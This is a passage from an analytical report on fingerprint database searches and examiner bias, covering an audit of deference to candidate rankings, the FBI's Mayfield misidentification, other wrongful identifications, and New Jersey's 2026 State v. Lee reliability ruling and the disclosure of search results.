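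Nobody appears to have published a national count of the laboratories that use blind verification. *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories* describes a project to examine the procedures that accredited American laboratories post online. The project would show stated policy rather than practice, and would leave out laboratories that keep their procedures private. Adoption can be slow even after a laboratory has committed to it. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* records one laboratory that partly adopted the recommendation on conflicts in June 2024 but was still developing its document on blind verification.

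### A worked audit

Suppose an examiner has identified the rank 1 candidate as the source of a print on a window frame, and a reviewer wants to know whether the examiner judged the ridges or trusted the ranking. If the laboratory kept the records that the American drafts recommend, the reviewer could look for the following signs.

| Record | Suggests independent judgement | Suggests deference |
|---|---|---|
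| Marks on the latent print | The examiner made the important ones before the search | Most of them date from after the candidate appeared |
| Later changes | Visible detail in the latent print supports each one | They all bring the latent print closer to the exemplar |
| Candidates viewed | The examiner opened every candidate and recorded a decision on each | The examiner opened rank 1 and dismissed the rest together |
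| Differences between the prints | The notes explain each one by a visible sign, such as a smear | The notes mention none, or blame "distortion" without a sign of it |
| Ranks and scores | The examiner saw the scores after recording a conclusion | The notes use the rank or score as a reason for the identification |
| Verification | The verifier had clean images and marked them separately | The verifier's marks are a copy of the first examiner's |

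The examiner's marks and their timing are the most useful record, because they show what the examiner saw before the software returned any candidates. The list of candidates viewed is weaker evidence. An examiner may open only the top-ranked candidate because the agreement is overwhelming, or open all 20 without really looking at any. A single file can therefore raise a suspicion of deference but seldom prove it.

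A laboratory could test for deference by slipping 50 searches into an examiner's ordinary work after removing the true source from the results, so that every candidate is wrong. If the examiner compares one candidate per search and has a 1 percent chance of wrongly identifying each, three or more false identifications would occur about 1 percent of the time. To find out whether the ranking caused the errors, the laboratory could place equally close look-alikes lower on other lists. An examiner who accepts them only at rank 1 is probably deferring to the software, while one who accepts them at any rank needs more training in comparing prints.

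## When the checks fail: the Mayfield case and other wrongful accusations

In March 2004 three FBI fingerprint examiners agreed that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had no connection with the attack. Two months later a court-appointed expert examined the print and agreed. The software had ranked Mayfield only fourth, although people often cite the case as an example of examiners deferring to a computer. The search caused the error in another way, by finding a print that looked remarkably like the bomber's.

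### From Madrid to Oregon

The bombs exploded on commuter trains on 11 March. Spanish police found a stolen van near one of the stations and, inside it, a blue plastic bag containing detonators, according to the *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a 2006 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The police recovered two usable latent prints from the bag and sent images of these and other prints to the FBI.

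Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print unit, marked seven minutiae on one of the two prints from the bag and searched for it in the criminal, civil and suspected terrorist files. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people at the time. Each search returned up to 20 candidates. Green found no match in the civil or suspected terrorist files, but the fourth-ranked candidate from the criminal file seemed to match. After deciding that this person was the source, he stopped comparing the print with the other candidates, as the unit's practice allowed.

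At that point Green knew only an FBI number and that the exemplar came from a left index finger. The record behind the number showed that police had arrested Mayfield for car burglary as a teenager, and that the charge had been dismissed. Mayfield had also given his fingerprints to the Army, but the FBI had not loaded those into the searchable civil file, so the search could not have returned him if he had never been arrested.

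John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the identification on 19 March. Michael Wieners, the unit's chief, reviewed their results and agreed. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities and said they did not have time to finish the comparison. One of them thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

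FBI agents began watching Mayfield around the clock that afternoon. They learned that he was a Muslim and that he had once represented a man in a child custody dispute who was later convicted of a terrorism offence. They secretly searched his home and office. They found no evidence that he had been to Spain, and by April some of them thought he might have touched the bag in the United States before someone else took it to Spain.

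### The Spanish objection and the arrest

On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported that its comparison with Mayfield's prints was "negativo". The FBI Laboratory replied within two days that it was absolutely confident of the match, before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences they could not reconcile. They agreed to look again.

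The FBI had planned to ask Mayfield for an interview in late May or June, but in early May reporters began asking about an American suspect. On 6 May, agents arrested him as a material witness, someone a court can detain because their testimony matters to a case and they might not answer a subpoena. According to the affidavit given to the judge, the FBI considered the match a "100% identification", and the Spanish police were believed to have "felt satisfied" with it after the April meeting. Two Spanish officials who attended that meeting told the Inspector General's investigators that nobody on their side had expressed agreement.

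The affidavit also suggested that Mayfield had travelled on false documents, because the FBI could find no record of a trip in his own name. The officials whom investigators questioned could point to no evidence of such documents, other than the fingerprint, from when they first drafted that claim. The lack of a travel record should have raised doubts about the identification, but it became a reason to think Mayfield might flee.

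Mayfield spent two weeks in jail, booked under a false name. For the first six days he was in a unit where prisoners were locked in their cells 22 hours a day, and guards strip-searched him after court appearances and visits from his lawyers. The crimes under investigation were punishable by death.

When Mayfield's lawyers asked for his release, the judge ordered an independent examination of the print. The lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner, from three experts the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger.

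On the same day, the Spanish police told the FBI they had identified the real source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. They had found his name in documents at a flat where suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up, and they had his fingerprints on file because of an immigration violation. His right middle finger matched the disputed print, and his right thumb matched the second print on the bag.

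The government released Mayfield on 20 May but still maintained that the print was his. It dropped the case four days later, when the FBI withdrew the identification and declared the print of "no value". This left Mayfield under suspicion because the FBI had not excluded him. Its examiners did not identify Daoud until June. In November 2006 the government paid Mayfield $2 million and formally apologised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$2 million, apology settle FBI fingerprint error case*.

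### How the examiners went wrong

Investigators seldom have the true source's prints when they study a false identification, but Daoud's prints allowed them to check, feature by feature, what Green had seen. Green had charted 15 minutiae that he believed the latent print shared with Mayfield's finger. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that ten of them were real features, which FBI examiners also used later to identify Daoud. Mayfield's finger had minutiae in roughly the same ten places, with the same numbers of ridges between them. Moses said that he had never before seen or read of two different people's prints sharing even eight.

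The other five minutiae did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous spots in the latent print, and none was among the seven Green had marked before the search. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that Green had seen these features in Mayfield's clear exemplar and then read them into the latent print, an error it called circular reasoning.

Green's original seven marks are even better evidence of this. After he saw Mayfield's exemplar, he changed the type or position of five of them, and all five then fit Mayfield better. Daoud's prints showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five. He told investigators that he routinely disregarded his search markings when he compared prints, so he never had to explain why he had rejected his first reading.

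The American draft of 2022 has an eight-minutia rule and limits later changes. It would probably have flagged this comparison, because Green marked seven minutiae and later altered five. He may have noticed more than seven, since examiners often mark only some of the minutiae for a search, but the FBI did not then require a fuller record.

The examiners also relied on very small details, such as pores, the shapes of ridge edges and tiny dots between ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a rolled print the Army had taken from Mayfield, but not in a flat impression of the same finger made that day, nor in the prints from his teenage arrest. None of the small details the FBI cited turned out to match Daoud. Many other small details in the latent print did not match Mayfield, but the examiners apparently put those down to normal variation, even though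 they accepted blurred details as evidence when they agreed.

The examiners treated larger differences in the same way. The upper left part of the latent print contained clear features that were missing from Mayfield's exemplars. Under the FBI's rule, one unexplained difference rules out an identification. Green attributed these features to a second touch, by another person or by a part of Mayfield's finger that no exemplar had recorded. But the ridges flowed smoothly across the supposed boundary, with none of the crossed or misaligned ridges that a second touch often leaves.

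Distances between minutiae also failed to match. One pair was 1.52 millimetres apart in the latent print and 1.09 in Mayfield's exemplar. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting. The investigators' consultants rejected this, partly because some distances were too long while others in the same direction were too short. Each explanation might have been plausible alone, but together they required too many coincidences.

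The agreement was weaker than a count of 15 points implies. Of the ten real minutiae, Green had correctly identified the type, such as a ridge ending or a split, in only three. Counting only the reliable points might have exposed the problem. FBI policy required a supervisor's written approval for identifications based on fewer than 12 minutiae, but Green had counted 15, so he did not need it. The supervisor would probably have been Wieners, who agreed with the identification.

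The FBI at first blamed a poor digital image, but its own examiners and the outside experts agreed that the image was good enough to avoid the error. Mayfield's religion cannot explain the original identification, because the examiners did not know it then, but they had learned of it, and of his former client, by the time the Spanish police objected. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that knowledge of Mayfield's religion and former client had probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but it considered overconfidence in the FBI's examiners and the similarity of the prints more important.

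### What the search did, and what the ranking did not

The investigators disagreed with some leading fingerprint experts about the computer's role. In June 2004 the FBI had convened a panel of seven experts, who blamed the "power of the IAFIS match" and the pressure of a famous case. IAFIS was the search system used at the time. One panel member wrote that the examiners believed strongly in the technology.

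The Office of the Inspector General rejected this. The computer had returned a list rather than a single name, and three people on it scored higher than Mayfield. Green had found no match for the same print in two other files, and none for at least seven other prints from Madrid. He knew that most searches fail. An examiner who trusted the ranking would have been more likely to choose somebody above Mayfield.

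That is a convincing answer to the claim that Green deferred to the ranking. He may still have had a vaguer expectation that such a huge search had found the right person, and it could have grown once he noticed the resemblance. We can't tell from the records, because nobody wrote down what the examiners were thinking at the time. But the ten shared minutiae explain why Green became interested in Mayfield, without assuming that rank or score influenced him.

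The search supplied that resemblance, and could have done so even if Green had never seen a score. Daoud's prints were in Spanish records, and there is no sign that the FBI's database contained them. If it didn't, every candidate on Green's lists was wrong, and the search could have helped only by returning no convincing candidate.

Ken Smith, a member of the 2004 panel, had spent 14 years on the board that investigated complaints about certified examiners. He told the investigators that he had encountered 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search. This suggests that similar prints found in databases are a particular danger, but the figures are one person's recollection of the errors that reached the board. They would also be weaker evidence if computer searches had produced most of the identifications in those years.

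The examiners deferred to one another. Wieners said that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. He also said that since becoming unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers caught very few of their mistakes.

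Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so the investigators could not show that knowing Green's conclusion had influenced him. They thought it significant that Moses had reached the same result, since he was outside the FBI and had no colleague to please. But Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion, and he later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake could reflect that knowledge, the similarity of the prints, or both. The Spanish laboratory rejected the match despite knowing what the FBI had concluded, so that knowledge did not make the error inevitable.

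The Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI document its analysis before comparing prints, adopt blind verification, and review old cases in which a suspect was identified from a single latent print searched by computer. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Tasia Scolinos on The United States' Settlement with Brandon Mayfield* (2006) reports that the FBI adopted many of the recommendations.

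### Other false identifications

In 2002 someone killed an elderly woman, Helen Sailor, in her flat in Elkhart, Indiana, and left a print on her medicine container. *Fingerprint Misidentification* (Alice, 2012) reports that police asked a county detective, Dennis Chapman, to compare it with the fingerprints of a suspect, Lana Canen. He wrongly said they matched, and a court convicted her of murder in 2005. According to a federal appeals court account quoted by LLRX, Chapman was trained only to compare clean prints from known people. More than seven years after the trial, he withdrew his testimony and a judge overturned the conviction. Police had not found Canen through search software, and a competent examiner would have been a better safeguard than any change to a candidate list.

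Naming a suspect can also prevent the database search that would find someone else. According to the Office of the Inspector General, an FBI examiner at the time of the Mayfield case who received a suspect's prints compared those first, and searched the database only if they did not match. If the examiner wrongly identified the suspect, the examination ended there, even if the true source's prints were in the database.

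It is unclear how the accused person's prints came to be compared in the other cases, so none of them can fairly be blamed on software. Dwight Gomas is the most likely to have been found by a search, because he lived in Georgia and was accused of robbing a jewellery shop in Queens, New York. The Innocence Project's *The Wrong Prints* (2009) reports that he was in Atlanta, more than 800 miles away, at the time. As his trial approached, a detective doing a routine check of the evidence saw that the prints did not match. By then Gomas had spent 523 days in jail. According to NBC New York, he had lost his place at a cooking school, and his girlfriend and their child had moved in with another man.

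New York City paid him $145,000, or about $277 for each day in jail. The size of a settlement is a poor measure of how long an error kept someone locked up. Mayfield was held for two weeks and received almost 14 times as much in total, although his claim also involved secret searches and a public accusation of terrorism.

Beniah Dandridge lost far more time, spending 20 years in prison. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Beniah Dandridge* explains that Alabama charged him with murder in 1995 solely because a state examiner said that bloody fingerprints at the scene were his. The only other evidence at trial came from a jail informant who received a shorter sentence for testifying. State and federal courts later cited the fingerprints as a reason to reject his appeals. He was released in 2015, when long-delayed testing showed that the match was wrong. The Equal Justice Initiative, which represented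 him, blames officials for refusing for years to carry out the tests (*EJI Calls For Reforms in Access to Testing of Forensic Evidence*, 2015).

In another case, Stephan Cowans was convicted of the 1997 shooting of a Boston police officer, partly because of a fingerprint. While he was in prison, DNA tests pointed to someone else. Examiners then looked at the print again and found that it was not his, and he was released in 2004.

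In April 2015 a New York police examiner linked a known person to a print from a crime scene in Brooklyn, and two more examiners verified the identification. About a month later the department established that this person could not have left the print. According to the *Notification Letter* (2023), nobody was arrested or prosecuted because of the mistaken identification. Three examiners also agreed on the wrong person in the Mayfield case, but Mayfield was arrested before the error was corrected.

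None of these cases is known to have started with a clerical mix-up, such as a card filed under the wrong name. That kind of mistake would be easier to correct, because fresh prints from the accused would reveal it. When the FBI obtained fresh prints from Mayfield after his arrest, Green looked in them for the missing upper left detail. He didn't find it but still believed the latent print was Mayfield's.

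In recent wrongful arrests that followed facial-recognition searches, the process failed at a different stage. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a theft of watches, after a search had linked a blurred image from a shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph. The search result was only a lead, so detectives showed a set of photographs that included his to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and she chose him. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and after the victim had picked out her photograph in a similar way. Neither arrest followed a formal identification by one trained examiner and verification by a second, which laboratories require for fingerprints. A witness is a weak substitute for these checks, because the software has already selected a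 face that resembles the offender's. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to stop making arrests based on a face search alone.

### Why the true number is unknown

By 2023, the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded more than 3,000 known wrongful convictions in the United States. Morgan (2023) studied 732 of them in which the registry had listed false or misleading forensic evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023) summarises the results. The cases included 87 latent print examinations, of which about 40 (46 percent) were associated with some kind of error, such as misleading testimony or a failure to report useful evidence. About 16 of the 87 (18 percent) involved a wrong identification or classification.

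Almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who had clearly broken basic standards. Canen's case fits that description, but in Mayfield's, experienced examiners made an honest mistake about a very similar print. Honest mistakes may be rarer among wrongful convictions, but they are also harder to discover. A lack of training or a faked print leaves evidence of its own, while another competent examiner may also find a very similar print convincing.

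Morgan began with cases that had already ended in a wrongful conviction, so the 18 percent is not an error rate for fingerprint work. The figure of 16 also cannot be the total number of people examiners have wrongly identified, because the registry counts convictions and so leaves out Mayfield, Gomas and the person in Brooklyn.

The known errors usually came to light because of something most cases lack. In Mayfield's case, a foreign police force was examining the same print, and a raid produced the real source's name. In Cowans's case, there was DNA evidence. An ordinary burglary may have no other physical evidence, and once the laboratory has identified somebody, it has little reason to keep searching for the person who left the print.

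Guilty pleas remove another chance to find the error. Most American convictions come from pleas, and a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the trial at which a defence expert might have challenged the match. An innocent person may plead guilty if the fingerprint seems impossible to refute and the sentence after a trial would be much longer. The laboratory's records will then show the mistaken identification as correct, and the plea will appear to confirm it.

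Unidentified prints get more attention, but not always much. *Fingerprint Databases As Post-Conviction Tools* (Halkides, 2022) explains that when new exemplars enter a database, the system may alert an analyst only if a match scores above a high threshold. Some agencies search again every year without that threshold, but many do not. Halkides wants every state to give convicted people a right to fingerprint searches like the one that exists for DNA.

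Tennessee passed such a law in 2021, and the same kind of search that led the FBI to Mayfield has since helped to free a man there, Eric Wright, who had been convicted of a 1989 crime. Investigators had lifted prints from an orange juice bottle, a cash register and a cooler door, but had never matched them to anyone. In December 2024 the Tennessee Innocence Project, which represented Wright, asked for a database search, which returned another person as a candidate.

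## Reporting the result and defending it in court

Nobody at the trial has to explain the software's ranking if the court treats the examiner's opinion as the evidence and the database search only as a way to find someone to compare. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence in *State v. Lee*, where the suspect had come from a database search.

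### Five prints from a restaurant

On 28 September 2018, someone broke into the Wing King restaurant in Moorestown, New Jersey, and stole a bag containing $168. Two nights later, an intruder in a similar two-tone sweatshirt lifted the cash register but left with nothing. A detective found one latent print on a pizza oven after the first burglary and four on the bottom of the register after the second. A state laboratory then ran an AFIS search. In *State v. French G. Lee*, New Jersey's chief justice, Rabner (2026), quotes the prosecution's statement that "[t]he AFIS algorithm confirmed that there was a hit", with Lee as the suspected source.

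Michael Wiltsey, a lieutenant in the county prosecutor's office, compared the five prints with Lee's known prints and testified that all five came from Lee. He counted between 18 and 34 matching points in each comparison. Nothing else connected Lee with the burglaries. The intruder had covered most of his face, and police did not search Lee's home or phone. Lee's trial lawyer told the jury that the man on the video was white or possibly Hispanic, and definitely not Lee. The jury convicted Lee in March 2023, and the judge imposed a six-year sentence.

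Lee's lawyer on appeal, Lerer (2025), points out in *Supplemental Brief on Behalf of Defendant-Respondent* that Wiltsey compared the prints only after AFIS had returned Lee as a candidate and a grand jury had indicted him. Nobody asked Wiltsey to look at the other candidates. If no other examiner had compared the prints earlier, prosecutors charged Lee based on a search result, which OSAC's 2026 draft warns is not enough.

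Lerer also cites the Chinese test of two very similar pairs as evidence of what can happen in a case like Lee's. The comparison is weak because each Chinese pair involved one finger, whereas Wiltsey matched the five prints to four of Lee's fingers. A large database may well contain a stranger with one finger that resembles a latent print, but a stranger with four such fingers would be an extraordinary coincidence. However, this argument relies on Wiltsey's own count of the matching points, and in the Mayfield case 5 of the 15 points that the FBI examiner charted did not exist.

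A fuller account of the search might have helped the prosecution. Five separate searches that each put Lee at rank 1 would be far better evidence than one search that returned Lee, followed by four comparisons with his prints. Rabner gives no ranks or scores and does not say how many searches the laboratory ran. The size of the database is also unclear, because Rabner describes AFIS as a database used across the country, while the state's lawyers, Feigenbaum, Shultz and Caroccia (2025), describe it in *Supplemental Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* as a collection that the state maintains.

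### Two scientific reports, read both ways

Before the trial, Lee's lawyer asked the judge to exclude the fingerprint evidence, relying on two reports that American defence lawyers often cite. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that ACE-V was too general to count as a validated method, did not guard against bias, and could not ensure that two examiners would reach the same result. It also rejected claims of a zero error rate as scientifically implausible. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) accepted fingerprint comparison as "foundationally valid", but warned that its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than many jurors would expect.

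PCAST calculated its error rates from the 2011 FBI study and the Miami-Dade study, leaving out inconclusive answers. The false positive rate was 1 in 604 in the FBI study, with an upper limit of 1 in 306 to allow for chance. In the Miami-Dade study it was 1 in 24, with an upper limit of 1 in 18.

Both sides simplified these numbers in their own favour. Lee's trial lawyer gave the judge 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 as the error rates, although they were upper limits. Feigenbaum and colleagues converted 1 in 604 and 1 in 24 to accuracies of "over 99%" and "greater than 95%", which ignores missed matches. Neither side's figures give the chance that an identification is wrong.

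The state relied mainly on precedent. New Jersey courts had admitted fingerprint evidence since 1914, and under *State v. Olenowski*, a 2023 ruling that set the state's current test for expert evidence, older rulings stand unless the underlying science has changed. Feigenbaum and colleagues argued that it had not. They said examiners' errors affect how much weight jurors should give the evidence, and lawyers can bring those errors out in cross-examination. They also objected to the time and work a hearing would require, since the one in *Olenowski* had lasted 42 days and involved 16 witnesses. In addition, Lee's trial lawyer had agreed to do without a hearing.

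Lerer replied that there was no earlier finding of reliability to overturn, because no New Jersey court had ever reported a decision based on a reliability hearing. The 1914 court had applied a Latin maxim that anyone skilled in an art should be believed.

Both sides drew on law professor Brandon Garrett's survey of 316 American rulings on fingerprint evidence since 1993, when the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of expert evidence. Feigenbaum and colleagues stress that no jurisdiction treats the evidence as inadmissible, but Lerer points out that in 241 of the rulings, judges relied on earlier decisions or took admissibility as established. That makes the agreement among courts much less impressive, because judges who follow one another, like verifiers who already know the first examiner's answer, provide little independent confirmation.

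The defence had the better argument on whether the science had changed. Sinins and Biglin (2025) note in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Wilson Center for Science and Justice* that researchers published the first properly designed accuracy study in 2011, a century after the first published American decision to admit fingerprints. They also quote Harry Edwards, the federal judge who co-chaired the 2009 committee, who said he had assumed that forensic methods were well grounded in science and was "surprisingly mistaken". When prosecutors later cited Edwards for the view that the report was not meant to affect admissibility, he called this "a blatant misstatement of the truth".

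However, much of the new research favours the prosecution. Unlike in 2009, the state can now cite large tests in which examiners made few false identifications, so it has a good chance of winning the hearing it tried to avoid.

### What the court decided and what it left open

An appeals court reversed Lee's convictions in April 2025, after he had served more than two years. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Court Questions Century-old Fingerprint Evidence Protocol* (2025) reports that one of the court's concerns was that examiners could select false positives from fingerprint databases.

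The state supreme court agreed unanimously on 29 June 2026 that the trial judge should have held a hearing. Rabner writes that the lawyers' agreement to skip it did not relieve the judge of the duty to check the evidence. The trial judge had relied on federal rulings, but all four that the prosecution cited predated the 2016 report, and two predated the 2009 report. Rabner also criticised the defence for asking a judge to exclude long-accepted evidence without having any witnesses ready.

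The court appointed a retired appeals judge, Carmen Messano, as special adjudicator to hear experts and answer three questions:

1. Does the fingerprint evidence from Lee's trial meet the state's reliability test?
2. If it does, should courts limit how parties use such evidence?
3. If so, what should the limits be?

Messano will also consider whether judges need new jury instructions on fingerprints.

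The court expressed no view on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable. It did not reverse Lee's convictions, although Rabner writes that they cannot stand if the evidence proves unreliable. It also postponed deciding whether the judge should have asked prospective jurors about their views on fingerprints, and how much it mattered that witnesses told the jury the same man appeared in both videos.

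The court also did not address the search software. The trial objections that Rabner lists concern examiners, their method and their error rates. Messano could therefore hold a thorough hearing on ACE-V without anyone testing the AFIS algorithm. The second and third questions are broad enough to allow a rule on disclosing search results, if a party asks for one.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026) recalled Messano from retirement to serve from 1 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, or until a further order. Messano must update the court every 90 days. Once the final report arrives, the parties will have 30 days to file briefs and another 10 to reply. Messano had apparently not issued the report by early December 2026.

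### A lead or a piece of evidence

In *Lee*, the prosecution said the algorithm "confirmed" a hit, which describes the software as doing the examiner's job. The wording matters because the law treats a lead differently from evidence.

If the search is only a lead, the examiner's opinion must be justified without it, and the court has little reason to examine the software, even though the software selected the one person whose prints the examiner compared. If the search result is also evidence, someone must be able to explain how the system produced it and how often the system is wrong. Examiners such as Wiltsey are experts in comparing prints, and being able to use AFIS does not qualify them to defend its algorithm.

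A prosecutor may be tempted to call the search a lead when the defence asks about the software, but a confirmation when describing the strength of the case. Jurors could then count the same resemblance twice, since the ranking and the examiner's opinion both depend on how alike the ridges look.

Courts could avoid the problem by making prosecutors choose whether to use the computer's result as evidence. A prosecutor who relies only on the examiner should not tell jurors that the computer matched the defendant. One who wants jurors to hear the rank or score should call a witness who can explain what it means and present tests of the system the laboratory used.

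Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require a machine's output to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert witness. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the federal timetable it cannot take effect before December 2027.

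Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would do little about fingerprint searches, because the prosecution normally calls an examiner, and Rule 702, the ordinary rule on expert evidence, would then apply instead. Sinins and Biglin explain that a 2023 amendment to Rule 702 emphasised that the party offering an expert must show that the opinion is probably reliable. A judge could use that rule to stop an examiner from vouching for an algorithm, but would first have to notice that the testimony contained two claims, one about the ridges and one about the computer.

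### Candidate lists and source code

Defendants can more easily challenge a search if they can see its results. The other candidates on the list may include someone who lived near the scene or had committed similar burglaries. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defence and important to the outcome, but a defendant who has not seen the list may struggle to show that it meets that test. In 2018 a Florida appeals court rejected such a claim from Willie Lynch, who had not received the other photographs that a face search returned, partly because he could not show that the people in them resembled him. That was hard to do without the photographs.

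New Jersey has taken a more practical approach to face recognition. *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026), a summary of recent rulings, describes *State v. Miles*, a murder case in which the trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over thirteen kinds of information about a face search. The state supreme court rejected a fixed checklist. It upheld the order to disclose which tools and materials the state had used and how, but found the order to disclose source code premature without more evidence about whether it was needed.

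The ruling does not cover fingerprints, but a defendant like Lee could argue by analogy that the candidate list shows how the state used its software. The argument for disclosing source code is stronger when the program's output is itself the evidence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the prosecution wanted to present a DNA program's statistical results, and a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to the program's source code under an order protecting the vendor's secrets.

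The defence would usually learn more about a modern fingerprint search from the candidate list, the features the examiner entered, the software version and the results of tests with prints of known origin than from the source code. Even full access to the code would seldom explain a ranking, so it might not be worth a long fight. An independent expert could also repeat the search on the same system with the defendant's record removed, to see how closely the best remaining candidate resembles the latent print.

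### What a full report contains

A report on a database identification should describe how the search selected the suspect and what the examiners did afterwards. The table lists the main items alongside what is known about *Lee* from the opinion and briefs.

| Item in the report | Why the defence needs it | What is known in *Lee* |
|---|---|---|
| The search, the database and its size | A larger database contains more look-alikes | The state ran an AFIS search, but accounts of the database differ |
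| The suspect's rank and score, and the next candidate's score | A narrow gap means the software did not clearly prefer the suspect | Rabner gives none of these |
| The other candidates, and the examiner's decision on each | Another candidate may be the source | Wiltsey was not asked to compare them |
| The features marked before and after the examiner saw the exemplar | Later changes may show that the exemplar influenced the examiner | Wiltsey gave total counts of matching points |
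| The verifier's name, and what the verifier knew | A verifier who knows the first conclusion may simply agree | Wiltsey called the review independent |
| Error rates from relevant tests | Jurors may otherwise assume that examiners do not make mistakes | They came up in cross-examination |

According to Lerer, Wiltsey testified that a verifier had reviewed the conclusions independently, that no verifier had ever overturned a finding in a case Wiltsey was involved in, and that studies show verification catches all false positives. The state's lawyers, Shultz and Caroccia (2026), describe more careful testimony in *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs*. They write that Wiltsey said most studies omit verification and some of those that include it show it would catch the errors. Wiltsey also acknowledged a well-known false identification. Even on the state's account, jurors could have come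 away with too much confidence in verification, which failed repeatedly in the Mayfield case.

Shultz and Caroccia stress that the examiner, Wiltsey, had learned only the case name and the type of crime before starting, a restriction meant to limit bias. That was good practice, but a case name can reveal that the police already have a suspect.

The defence should receive the full report and have a say in how much of it the jury hears. Jurors who hear that police found the defendant in a fingerprint database may conclude that the defendant has a criminal record. Many people are on file for innocent reasons, such as a job application, but jurors may not know that. Under New Jersey's standard instruction, judges tell jurors not to speculate about why the prints were on file.

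### What the rules require

American rules cover overclaiming more fully than searches. The Justice Department forbids its examiners to testify that a print came from one person "to the exclusion of all others", or that the method is infallible or has a zero error rate. Those rules do not bind a county examiner such as Wiltsey. In federal criminal cases, prosecutors must give the defence, on request, a complete statement of their expert's opinions and the reasons for them. An examiner who regards the search as only a lead may not think of the candidate list as one of those reasons.

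England and Wales put more of the burden on the expert. The Criminal Procedure Rules require an expert's report to include the information a court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The party calling the expert must also disclose anything it knows of that might undermine the opinion. In *R v Buckley* (1999), the Court of Appeal said that judges should usually warn jurors that a fingerprint identification is an opinion and not conclusive. The Forensic Science Regulator's code has had statutory force since October 2023, and a court can take a breach into account.

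The English procedure rules do not mention ranks or scores either, but a close second candidate, or a decision to compare only the top-ranked candidate, could reasonably count as information bearing on reliability. An English defendant therefore has a clearer basis for asking about the search, although a laboratory that never recorded its decisions on the other candidates would have little to disclose.

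### "Identified" and more cautious wording

When an examiner testifies that a print "was identified" as the defendant's, jurors can easily take that conclusion as fact. In their 2017 review, Thompson and colleagues advised examiners to present their conclusions as opinions, acknowledge that they cannot exclude everyone else in the world, and mention that studies have found errors. In a 2018 draft, OSAC went further, telling examiners not to define an identification as the conclusion that two prints came from the same source.

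Wiltsey used the traditional wording, answering "yes" when the prosecutor asked whether Lee had made the prints. The judge had at first required a qualification such as "within a reasonable degree of probability", but withdrew the requirement before Wiltsey testified. The qualification would have added little, because nobody has defined what degree of probability is reasonable.

A statement of evidential strength instead describes how much better the findings fit one explanation than another. An examiner might testify that the agreement strongly supports the view that the defendant left the print. This leaves jurors to combine the fingerprint with the rest of the evidence, including a video that may show someone else. But without a calibrated measure, "strongly" is still the examiner's personal judgement. The Army laboratory's statistical wording supplies numbers, but they can mislead when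 a database search has picked out a suspect whose print merely resembles the one from the scene.

The two sides in *Lee* disagree less than their briefs suggest. Shultz and Caroccia accept that a jury instruction could describe fingerprint analysis as subjective and fallible. They also accept that an examiner cannot conclude that two prints share a source and exclude all other sources. They reject other proposals from the Innocence Project, including an instruction that fingerprints may not be unique. The prosecutor at Lee's trial had told jurors that every print "came from that man's hand", which is hard to reconcile with the state's later concession.

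### How jurors weigh the evidence

Jurors tend to come to court with great faith in fingerprints. Lerer cites a 2017 study by Jonathan Koehler in which people eligible for jury service estimated that examiners misidentify a print once in 5.5 million. The rate in the latest FBI-Noblis study was about 1 in 500 nonmated pairs, or 11,000 times higher. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but changing the denominator would not close a gap that large.

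Changing the wording of the conclusion may do little about this. In two experiments that Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell published in 2013, members of the public read about a case with fingerprint evidence. Their judgements of guilt changed little whether the examiner described the match simply or claimed near certainty. They gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible, whether in direct testimony or in cross-examination. An explanation of the examiner's method weakened the effect of that admission.

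Attacks by a lawyer seem less effective. Lerer cites another experiment by Koehler, on shoeprint evidence, in which cross-examination had no effect on verdicts or on people's confidence that the defendant was the source of the print. This may be because jurors trust an examiner's own admission more than a defence lawyer's criticism, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

This is a good reason for examiners to volunteer error rates instead of waiting for someone to ask. It also weakens the state's argument that cross-examination and a general instruction on experts are enough. But jurors who give the evidence less weight may not give it the right weight. An admission of possible error that sensibly reduces confidence in one smudged print could make them too sceptical of five clear prints from four fingers.

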